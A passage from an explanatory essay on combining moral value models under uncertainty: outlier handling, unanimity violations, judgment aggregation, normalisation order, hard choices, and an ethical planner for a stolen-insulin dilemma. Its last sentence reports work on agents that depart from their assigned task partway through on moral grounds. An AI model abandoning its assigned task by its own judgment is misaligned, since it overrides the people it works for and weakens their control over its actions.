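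If the models represent different people, an extreme verdict may not be an error. One diner may love the strange meal. Dropping her model would also take away her say about the soup, which is hard to justify because of one strong preference. If the survey had recorded her verdict wrongly, it would be reasonable to discard it, but asking her again would be better.

### Bad rows and bad cells

Statisticians face the same choice when a table of data contains errors. In a table of value models, each row would be a model, each column an action, and each cell the model's verdict on that action. Traditional robust methods treat each row as either clean or contaminated, and give a suspicious row less weight as a whole. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) points out that this can waste valuable information in the row's sound cells.

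Discarding a whole row for one wrong cell wastes much more data as the number of columns grows. If each cell independently has probability *ε* of being wrong, a row of *d* cells contains at least one wrong cell with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*d*. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) calculate in *Cellwise Outliers* that when 5% of cells are wrong, this probability is 51% for 14 columns and 97% for 70. At that error rate, an agent that dropped each model after its first wrong verdict could expect to keep only about 3% of its models after 70 actions, even though 95% of the verdicts were sound.

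Real data show the same pattern. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw analysed a survey in which 1,578 people chose which attributes, such as safety or style, they associated with 39 car brands. Their method flagged only 7% of the cells, but those cells were spread across 15 of the 39 brands.

The method predicts each cell from the other cells in its row, using relationships that hold across most of the table, and flags cells far from their predictions. This finds oddities that a search for extreme values would miss. In another dataset about cars, Hubert and colleagues mention a car with a recorded acceleration time of 0 seconds, which is obviously an error. The width of the Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable by itself and stands out only given the car's other features, such as its top speed. Similarly, a rating of 3 for a fish dish may be close to what other value models give it, but still look like a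 slip if the model that gave it rates every similar dish 9.

It is often impossible to tell from the data whether a row is bad or merely contains bad cells. In an example from Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, clean rows have four independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rows (10, 0, 0, 0), (√50, √50, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) are all at a distance of 10 from the centre, so they are equally unusual when assessed as whole rows. Checking each cell separately flags one bad cell in the first row, two in the second and four in the third. One practical rule is to treat a whole row as bad when too many of its cells look wrong.

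Raymaekers and Rousseeuw suggest that a statistician may not need to settle the question. If she removes the worst cells from a bad row until the rest looks normal, the row can do little further harm to her estimates. This is less reassuring for an agent because, unlike a statistician with a finished table, it will consult the same model about new actions. A general fault in the model may then produce errors large enough to mislead the agent but too small to flag.

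Hubert and colleagues describe a recent statistical method that gives each cell a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or discarding it. An agent could similarly lower a model's credence for one action while leaving it unchanged for the others.

### Credences that differ between actions

Szabo and Modgil develop this idea with a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains insulin, which could save many people if the blockade continues, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, but it can easily apply a rule to save lives where possible.

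The robot therefore gives each model a separate credence for each action. It multiplies the model's original credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that the credences for that action sum to 1. In the example, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates every act by its consequences. It has a credence of 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which uses established rules where they exist and calculated consequences where they do not. Verdicts that depend on calculation get a reliability of 0.1. The two-level model's verdict on the right room follows from a rule, so it gets a reliability of 1.

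For the right room, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which become 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. For the left room, both credences shrink by the same factor, so rescaling restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
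| Average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both models prefer the left room by one point, but the robot enters the right room. This violates the unanimity condition.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem affects a broad class of methods. Any method can violate unanimity if it meets two conditions. First, whenever one model's score for action *a* exceeds some model's score for action *b*, the combining rule must rank *a* above *b* under some set of action-specific credences. Second, the circumstances must be able, in principle, to adjust the original credences to any other values.

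The proof uses a case where every model ranks *b* above *a*, but one model scores *a* higher than another scores *b*. In the hospital, the two-level model gives the right room 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room only 1. If nearly all the credence for the right room goes to the two-level model, and nearly all the credence for the left room goes to act utilitarianism, the right room must win. Averaging meets the first condition. Multiplying by reliability factors meets the second, as does a more cautious adjustment that takes the smallest of the original credence and the factors.

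The theorem shows that violations are possible but doesn't estimate how often they occur. They can occur only if the two rooms' scores overlap. If the left room's lowest score were above the right room's highest, no weights could give the right room the higher average.

### The comparison with Simpson's paradox

Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation is not necessarily undesirable. They compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department, but men had a higher rate overall because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Departments correspond to models, men and women correspond to the two actions, and the distribution of applicants across departments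 corresponds to the credences.

The comparison explains how the reversal happens but gives little reason to act on it. To check whether departments treated men and women differently, one would compare applicants to the same department or hold the mix of departments fixed. The robot can similarly use the same credences for both rooms. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the left room leads by 2.2 to 1.2. With 0.13 and 0.87, it leads by 3.61 to 2.61. The left room leads by exactly one point under any shared set of credences, so the reversal comes entirely from using different credences for the two rooms.

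The reversal also depends on each model's zero point, which doesn't affect the ranking when all actions share the same credences. If both of act utilitarianism's scores rise by 1, the averages become 2.8 for the left room and 2.74 for the right, and the robot changes its choice even though the difference between the rooms is the same as before under each model. Action-specific credences therefore need scores with a meaningful zero.

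Rescaling can also discard the information that motivated the adjustment. The robot knows that neither model's score for the left room is reliable. But because both credences fall by the same factor, rescaling returns them to their original values, and the robot uses the left room's scores as if they were reliable.

Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot should not take those scores at face value, but correcting the scores is a better remedy. If the blockade has an even chance of ending soon, and the left room would then score 0 on both models, the left room's expected scores are 0.5 on act utilitarianism and 2 on the two-level model. The right room still scores 0 and 3. With the original credences, the averages are 1.1 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot enters the right room. The models are no longer unanimous, because the two-level model now prefers the right room.

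The same approach works for rules that fail in new situations. Szabo and Modgil mention a rule against vehicles in a park, whose drafters did not foresee that an ambulance might need to enter. An agent could reduce the weight of the rule's verdict, but working out what the rule's purpose implies for ambulances would be better. This isn't always possible. When the agent knows a verdict is doubtful but not in which direction it errs, a reliability factor may be the best substitute. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to use either of their two adjustments.

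### Trimming against a unanimous preference

A trimmed mean can violate unanimity for the same reason. It removes the most extreme scores separately for each action, so the averages for two actions may come from different sets of models. In an invented example, which does not come from Szabo and colleagues, every model prefers action *b* to action *a*.

| | Credence | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
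| First model | 0.15 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Second model | 0.10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Third model | 0.75 | 10 | 10.01 |

Let the agent drop whole models from each end, up to a total credence of *k* = 0.2. The third model has too much credence to drop. For *a*, the first model gives the lowest score, so the agent drops it. It cannot drop the second as well, because their combined credence is 0.25. For *b*, the second model gives the lowest score, so the agent drops that one and keeps the first. After rescaling, the averages are

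*a*: (0.10 × 1 + 0.75 × 10) / 0.85 = 8.94,

*b*: (0.15 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 10.01) / 0.90 = 8.54.

The agent chooses *a*, even though it is worse than *b* on every model. This is because the low score that remains for *b* has a credence of 0.15, while the one that remains for *a* has a credence of only 0.10.

Szabo and colleagues define the trimmed mean without rescaling. The totals are then 7.60 for *a* and 7.69 for *b*, so *b* wins, but only because the scores are positive. Subtracting 20 from every score leaves each model preferring *b* by the same margin, but the totals become −9.40 and −10.31, so *a* wins. This happens because *b* keeps more credence than *a*, and keeping more credence lowers the total when scores are negative. Negative scores are normal in their framework, as in their case of the robot in the hallway. Their trimmed mean can therefore violate unanimity with or without rescaling.

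Cutting exactly 0.2 of the credence from each end solves the problem. For *a*, the agent removes all of the first model and 0.05 of the second. For *b*, it removes all of the second and 0.10 of the first. It also removes 0.20 of the third model for both actions. The averages are

*a*: (0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 10) / 0.60 = 9.25,

*b*: (0.05 × 1.2 + 0.55 × 10.01) / 0.60 = 9.28.

If every model prefers *b* to *a*, an exact cut always ranks *b* higher. For each action, the models can be arranged in a line from lowest score to highest, with each model taking up a length equal to its credence. At every point along the line, the score for *b* is higher than the score for *a*. An exact cut keeps the same stretch of both lines, so the average for *b* must be higher. The weighted median also ranks *b* higher, for the same reason. An exact cut can still violate the stronger form of unanimity in Harsanyi's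 theorem, since it may ignore an improvement that affects only the trimmed models' scores.

Dropping a model for all actions also avoids the reversal. Without the first model, *a* averages 8.94 and *b* averages 8.96. Lowering a model's credence for all actions avoids it too, because the agent still compares all the actions with one set of weights. Neither response can overturn a preference that all the remaining models share.

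An agent that rejects a single verdict can keep the models' weights equal by replacing the verdict instead of deleting it. Statisticians sometimes replace a flagged value in a table with the value that the rest of the table predicts, or with the nearest acceptable limit. Limiting every rating to the range from 0 to 10 would lower the strange meal's average from 101.8 to 2.8. Such a cap never reverses the order of two ratings, so the agent cannot end up strictly preferring an action that every model ranks lower. But capping also weakens justified warnings. In the variant with a possible allergy, it raises the tenth model's rating from −1,000 to 0, so the strange meal's average becomes 7.2 and the diner would order it instead of the ordinary meal.

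### Verdicts that conflict with one another

So far the verdicts have been scores for separate actions. Some verdicts are also logically connected, and an agent that accepts or rejects them one at a time can contradict itself. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses this problem, known as the discursive dilemma or doctrinal paradox. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable if and only if she did a certain thing and had an obligation not to do it.

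| | Did she do it? | Was she obliged not to? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for liability and denies that the defendant is liable. An agent that rejects the outlying verdict on each question reaches the same inconsistent result. It overrules the third judge on the first question, the second judge on the second and the first judge on the third, and ends up with a combination of views that no judge holds.

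Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce consistent collective judgments if it also meets three minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of individual judgments, treat all the judges alike, and settle every question in the same way, using only the judgments on that question.

A court can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two ways to do this. The judges can vote on the two conditions for liability and derive the verdict from the results, in which case she is liable, or they can vote on liability alone, in which case she is not. An agent that only has to choose an action can combine the models' final verdicts and ignore their reasons. This works less well if the agent must explain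 its choice or apply the accepted reasons to later cases.

Numerical scores can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a charity considers two projects and gives equal credence to three models, all of which score doing nothing at 0. The first model scores each project at 3. The second scores them at 3 and −4, and the third at −4 and 3. Each model scores doing both projects as the sum of its two scores, which gives 6, −1 and −1. The median is 3 for each project but −1 for the pair. If the charity judges each project separately by its median, it will approve both, even though doing both has a lower median than doing nothing. Averaging cannot produce this conflict, because the pair's average is always the sum of the two projects' averages, in this case 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

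Removing a whole model preserves the connections among each remaining model's verdicts, but the combined verdicts may still be inconsistent. They are guaranteed to be consistent if only one model is left, or if the agent combines the models in a way that preserves those connections, as averaging does when the connections are sums.

### When near-copies outvote a distinct view

An agent that drops models for disagreeing with the majority also has to check why the majority agrees. Suppose nine of the ten models of a diner's tastes learned from the same restaurant reviews, while the tenth learned from what she ordered over several years. The nine will tend to agree whether or not the reviews describe her tastes well. The tenth will look like an outlier because it is the only one that learned from different evidence.

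The weight of a majority depends on how independent the models' errors are. Suppose ten models answer a yes-or-no question about her tastes, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the models err independently and nine disagree with the tenth, the odds favour the nine by 4^8, or about 65,000 to one. If the nine are exact copies, their agreement counts as only one answer, and the odds are even. Real ensembles fall between these two cases.

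Robust statistics offers no protection if most of the copies are flawed. Methods for detecting bad rows require at least half of the rows to be clean. They define an outlier by its distance from the pattern that most of the data follow, so a perfect model will be an outlier when the flawed copies set that pattern.

The agent can reduce the danger by assigning credence to each distinct view and then dividing it among the versions of that view. If the nine copies share 0.5 and the tenth model has the other 0.5, neither view is an outlier. The designer must then decide which models count as versions of one view. The same difficulty arose for My Favourite Theory with variants of utilitarianism. Shared training data and past errors on the same questions are useful evidence that learned models are versions of one view. Agreement alone is not, since two independent models may agree because both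 are right.

### Telling a reformer from a broken model

A distinct view may also be a moral advance. Imagine ten value models in a society that accepts slavery. Nine give buying a slave an ordinary score, and the tenth scores it at −1,000. On most other questions, the tenth model agrees with the rest. Dropping the tenth model would remove a correct view. Ignoring only its extreme verdict is hardly better, because the model would then count mostly on questions where it agrees with the others.

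Hubert and colleagues note that an outlier may be a gross error or valuable information. In the survey of car brands, one flagged cell was Volvo's unusually high safety score. It did not fit the pattern of the brand's other scores, but it matched Volvo's reputation as one of the safest makes. A large deviation needs an explanation, but we can't infer the explanation from the deviation's size.

Varying the case can help distinguish a reformer from a broken model. A reformer's verdict should stay the same when somebody rewords the case, but change when a morally relevant feature does, for example if the person is a paid worker who is free to leave. A broken model's verdict may change with a person's name, or be the same for a slave and an employee. Support from the other models' principles is also evidence for the verdict. If the other nine models already include the principle that imprisoning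 innocent people is wrong, that principle gives some reason to condemn slavery too, and the tenth model may only be applying it more consistently.

A made-up example shows how much such checks can matter. Suppose 10% of models are broken, 1% are reformers and the other 89% are sound. Broken models and reformers give an extreme verdict on this kind of question half the time, and the rest give one by mistake 1% of the time. A model that gives an extreme verdict then has only about an 8% chance of being a reformer.

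The agent then runs two checks that take little effort. First, it rewords the case several times. Suppose a reformer's verdict survives rewording with probability 0.95, and a mistaken verdict with probability 0.2. If the verdict survives, the probability that it came from a reformer rises to 29%. Next, the agent checks whether the verdict follows from a principle that the other models accept. If this is true of 80% of reformers' verdicts and 10% of mistaken ones, and the two checks are independent, a positive result raises the probability to 76%.

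Evidence from outside the models can be more decisive. The agent can listen to the people the practice affects, or find out whether others reached the same verdict from different starting points. It can also check the model's record. A model deserves more attention if people came to accept its earlier lone verdicts after reflection. Sometimes the dispute is about a fact. If a model rates a dish −1,000 because of an allergy, a medical test can settle the dispute without any theory of outliers.

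None of these checks is conclusive. A systematically broken model can be stable, and it can derive a terrible verdict from a principle that sounds acceptable. People may also accept a verdict because somebody argued for it skilfully. The check against shared principles is biased towards modest reforms that extend an accepted principle. A model that starts from a new premise, as the first claims that animal suffering matters may have seemed to do, can fail this check and still be right.

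When the agent cannot find the fault in a model, it has a reason to give the model a low credence, such as 0.001, rather than zero, because under Bayes's rule no later evidence can raise a credence of zero. The agent can still use a cap or an exact trim to stop the model's large scores from controlling the current choice, and keep the model for later tests.

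## How the order of the steps changes the choice

An agent that combines value models and excludes suspicious options may rescale the scores, remove actions, remove models and then combine the remaining scores. Both the rule it uses and the order of these steps can change its choice. In an invented example, four models score three actions, A, B and C, and the scores are comparable without rescaling.

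| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Second model | 0.3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Third model | 0.2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth model | 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 200 |

Five rules lead to three different choices.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.8 | 6.3 | 21.5 | C |
| Weighted median | 7 | 6 | 2 | A |
| Trimmed mean, cutting exactly 0.1 of the credence from each end | 5.88 | 6.75 | 1.75 | B |
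| Average without the fourth model | 5.67 | 6.89 | 1.67 | B |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | 1 | A |

C has the highest average only because the fourth model gives it a 200, though any score above 48 from that model would have been enough. None of the other four rules selects C, but they differ on whether to select A or B. The first model scores B four points higher than A, while the others score A higher by one, one and six points. Weighted by credence, these differences come to 1.6 points for B and 1.1 for A, so B has the higher average. The median doesn't depend on the size of the first model's difference, and it selects A because models with 0.6 of the credence give A a 7. The lowest-score rule also selects A, but only because the fourth model gives B a 1.

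That 1 comes from the same model as the 200. If the agent drops the fourth model before applying the lowest-score rule, the lowest scores are 4 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, so it chooses B. If it applies the rule first and then inspects only the winner's scores of 4, 7, 7 and 7, it finds nothing odd and keeps A. An agent that uses this rule should therefore check its models first, including their scores for actions that are unlikely to win.

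### Removing an action before or after rescaling

Removing C doesn't affect the comparison of A and B under any of these rules, because none of them uses one action's scores to evaluate another. Normalisation, however, scores each action relative to the others. Suppose the four models have no common unit, so the agent rescales each model's scores to give its worst action on the menu 0 and its best 1. Suppose also that the agent uses a typicality screen, which excludes C.

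| Order of steps | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale with C on the menu, then remove C | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.10 | B |
| Remove C, then rescale | 0.6 | 0.4 | | A |

C would lose either way, but including it changes how much each model's preference between A and B counts. With C included, the first model's four-point preference for B is two-thirds of its range, while the second and third models' preferences for A are a sixth and a fifth of theirs. Without C, each model's preference between A and B spans its full range, so all the preferences count equally and the agent follows the models with more combined credence. Normalising by variance produces the same reversal.

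Rescaling first preserves the information that the first model's preference is relatively strong. But it also lets the 200 set the fourth model's scale, which shrinks that model's six-point preference for A to 3% of its range. If the 200 is an error, one bad score has left the model's other scores with almost no influence. Capping it at 10 before rescaling would raise the preference to two-thirds of the range, although B would still win by 0.81 to 0.70.

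The agent can make the order irrelevant by fixing each model's range in advance over a wide set of actions. Suppose the ranges are 10 points for each of the first three models and 200 for the fourth. B then leads A by about 0.11, whether or not C is among the options. The choice still depends on which actions belong to the wide set. If one of them had a score low enough to widen the first model's range beyond about 30 points, A would win in either order.

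*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* warns against letting the probabilities that weight these actions change as the agent learns, because she might then have to choose one action knowing she would later wish she had chosen another. The paper also rejects using all conceivable actions, partly because an action's score may depend on the alternatives. For example, rescuing one child from a fire looks worse if rescuing two would have been just as easy.

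### When no action passes

Suppose the screen admits only actions that ordinary people would take at least 1% of the time in the agent's situation. The only actions available today are A, which they would take 0.6% of the time, B (0.3%) and C (0.001%), so none passes. The agent could lower the cut-off. If it does so gradually, A passes first and the agent takes it without considering B. If it goes straight to 0.3%, both pass and the agent takes B, which has the higher average. The designer should therefore specify in advance how far to relax the screen, and set a floor that still excludes actions like C.

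A default avoids this problem only if someone has checked that it is safe in the circumstances. For example, stopping is usually a good default for a car, but a bad one on a railway crossing.

The agent could also gather evidence before choosing, which is worthwhile if the evidence is expected to raise its score by more than waiting lowers it. Suppose it has ruled out C and can find out for certain which model is right. It will choose B if the first model is right and A otherwise, for an expected score of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4. Choosing B immediately has an expected score of 6.3, so evidence can raise the expected score by at most 1.1 points. If waiting would lower the score by more than that, the agent should act now.

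This calculation assumes that one model is right. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses choices where even complete information would not identify a best option. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. If the two were equally good, the improved one would now be better. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would probably not have settled his choice. In Wang's view, experts could be certain of their values, agree with one another, and still find that no single way of weighting those values was correct. Some philosophers argue instead that such choices are hard only because we don't know enough.

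An agent that maximises a weighted sum can't recognise incommensurable options, because the sum always ranks one above the other or makes them equal. Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring rules with slightly different but acceptable weights, and treating a choice as hard when the rules disagree. Wang has not tested this proposal. If we apply it to the four models, A against B is a hard choice, and it stays hard unless A improves by at least four points on the first model. But A against C is also hard, because the fourth model prefers C, even though the other three prefer A. The method therefore works only if the agent has already removed models that nobody should accept.

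An agent that recognises a hard choice could ask a human, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Asking is often too slow for driving or algorithmic trading. Picking at random is quick and may be fair. It seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but inappropriate for a decision like the student's. People sometimes settle such decisions by reconsidering what matters most to them. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent do this as independently as people do, and leaves open whether anyone should develop it, because the agent might adopt objectives that conflict with ours.

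People can also answer some questions in advance. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances reduces regional inequality but increases transport time. The researchers identified the policies that could not be improved on one measure without a loss on another, and left the choice among them to policymakers. The chosen policy then ranks patients for each liver automatically, so nobody has to debate values while an organ is waiting.

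### Systems that don't report their doubts

An agent can ask for help only if it recognises that it needs it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared human and AI decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The language models it tested rarely expressed indecision, and did so much less often than people.

A system can also represent moral uncertainty without reporting it. Despite its title, *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) describes such a system. The data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport policies that differed in vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. A statistical model divided the commuters into three classes. About 14% cared only about tax, 65% cared about all four factors but especially injuries, and 22% cared mostly about travel time. The system averages the classes' scores for each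 policy, weighted by class size, and always picks the policy with the higher average.

Martinho and colleagues compared this system with one that fitted a single set of preferences to everybody. The two systems disagreed on 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies (1.7%). In those pairs, both systems scored the two policies within about 0.15 points of each other, while the original 16 policies spanned more than six points. Martinho and colleagues take the disagreements as a sign that moral uncertainty matters, though the effect is small.

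The average can hide much larger conflicts. One of the 16 policies reduces tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths, and another does the reverse. The safer policy has the higher average, 1.88 to 0.48, but two classes that together make up over a third of the population each prefer the other policy by more than three points. The system could report this split along with its choice, so people know when to look more closely.

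### Planning several steps ahead

The problem gets harder when the agent must choose a series of actions, because each one affects which are available later. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, developed an algorithm for such cases and tested it on a standard dilemma. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

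In the simpler of two versions, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he survives the wait with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, he and Carla both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death scored at −10, stealing has an expected score of −5 and waiting has an expected score of −8.4.

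An agent that looks only one hour ahead can make the worse choice here. Suppose we change the original case so that the theft itself subtracts another 2 points. Stealing then scores −7 and waiting for one hour scores −6, so the agent waits. If Hal survives, the agent makes the same comparison and waits again. Over the whole period, this policy scores −8.4, which is worse than stealing at the start.

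The planner's inputs are the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a time limit. It is also given a set of moral theories, which may evaluate events in different ways. For example, one may add up welfare, while another may only measure whether anybody broke the law. Kolker and colleagues use a ranking of the theories, with ties allowed, instead of credences, so that the people responsible for the system can put some theories ahead of others.

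The algorithm first discards any plan if another plan does better on one theory and at least as well on the rest. It then compares the remaining plans by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent imagines looking back from the end of each possible future and asks whether it would have reason to regret its decision. For example, a company might have to choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. It would regret making the beauty product because it missed the chance to save lives, but it would have no reason to regret the research even if it failed, because the risk was reasonable when it was taken.

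Kolker and colleagues say that a theory objects to a future if, by that theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects when the agent chose. A higher-ranked theory can block the objection if it favours the chosen plan. For each plan, the planner adds up, across the theories, the probability of ending in a future to which the theory objects. They call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest total.

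This example compares only two of Hal's plans, waiting throughout and stealing immediately, under utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing. Waiting is objectionable under utilitarianism in the 84% of futures in which Hal dies, while stealing is objectionable under the ban in every future. If the theories rank equally, the objections total 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so Hal should wait. If utilitarianism ranks higher, it blocks the ban's objections and he should steal.

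These totals would be the same if a death counted as −1,000 instead of −10. The planner therefore doesn't need a common unit for its theories, but, like a vote, its method doesn't account for how much is at stake under each theory.

### What the planner chose for Hal

The more detailed version lasts 200 minutes, divided into ten-minute steps. Hal may be arrested on his way to Carla's house, and he has to search for the insulin once inside. He can also leave money to compensate her. Kolker and colleagues treated Hal's and Carla's interests as separate theories. When the two theories ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109, but when Carla's interests ranked first, Hal had to wait at home.

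Kolker and colleagues suggest that the objections to stealing probably come from futures in which Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. Their second condition seems to rule this out, because no other plan gave Hal better prospects. Nobody could object on his behalf, so the objections must concern Carla.

Adding an absolute ban on stealing raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the choice. This differs from the two-plan calculation, probably because Hal often dies or gets caught before he finds the insulin. The ban counts only against futures in which he takes it, so it has little influence on a plan in which he rarely does.

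The planner can also work towards a practical goal within a budget. Without a budget, an ethical investment system might give all its money to charity and never do its job. In the insulin case, the goal was for Hal to have insulin, and each step used 1 unit of a budget of 18.5. The planner discarded plans that exceeded the budget before comparing the rest morally. With Carla's interests and the ban on stealing as the only theories, it chose a plan that involved stealing. The plan's non-acceptability was still 0, apparently because no remaining plan obeyed the ban, so the ban gave no grounds for preferring another one.

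This is the same problem as removing C before rescaling. A total of 0 means only that no remaining plan gives any theory grounds for an objection. An agent that screens its plans first should record what it removed so that someone can check whether the budget ruled out every honest plan.

If every remaining plan faces some objection, the planner takes the one with the lowest total. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with a system by Svegliato and colleagues that may return no plan when it can't satisfy its moral constraint. Returning no plan makes the failure obvious but leaves Hal without advice. The least objectionable plan is more useful in an emergency, and the agent could report a high total as a reason for a person to review the decision.

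The number of possible futures can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The insulin case, with 286 combinations of situation and time, took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Longer tasks may require the agent to reconsider after it has started. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds moral considerations into both planning and execution so that an agent can depart from its assigned task partway through, but when it should do so may depend on the moral framework.
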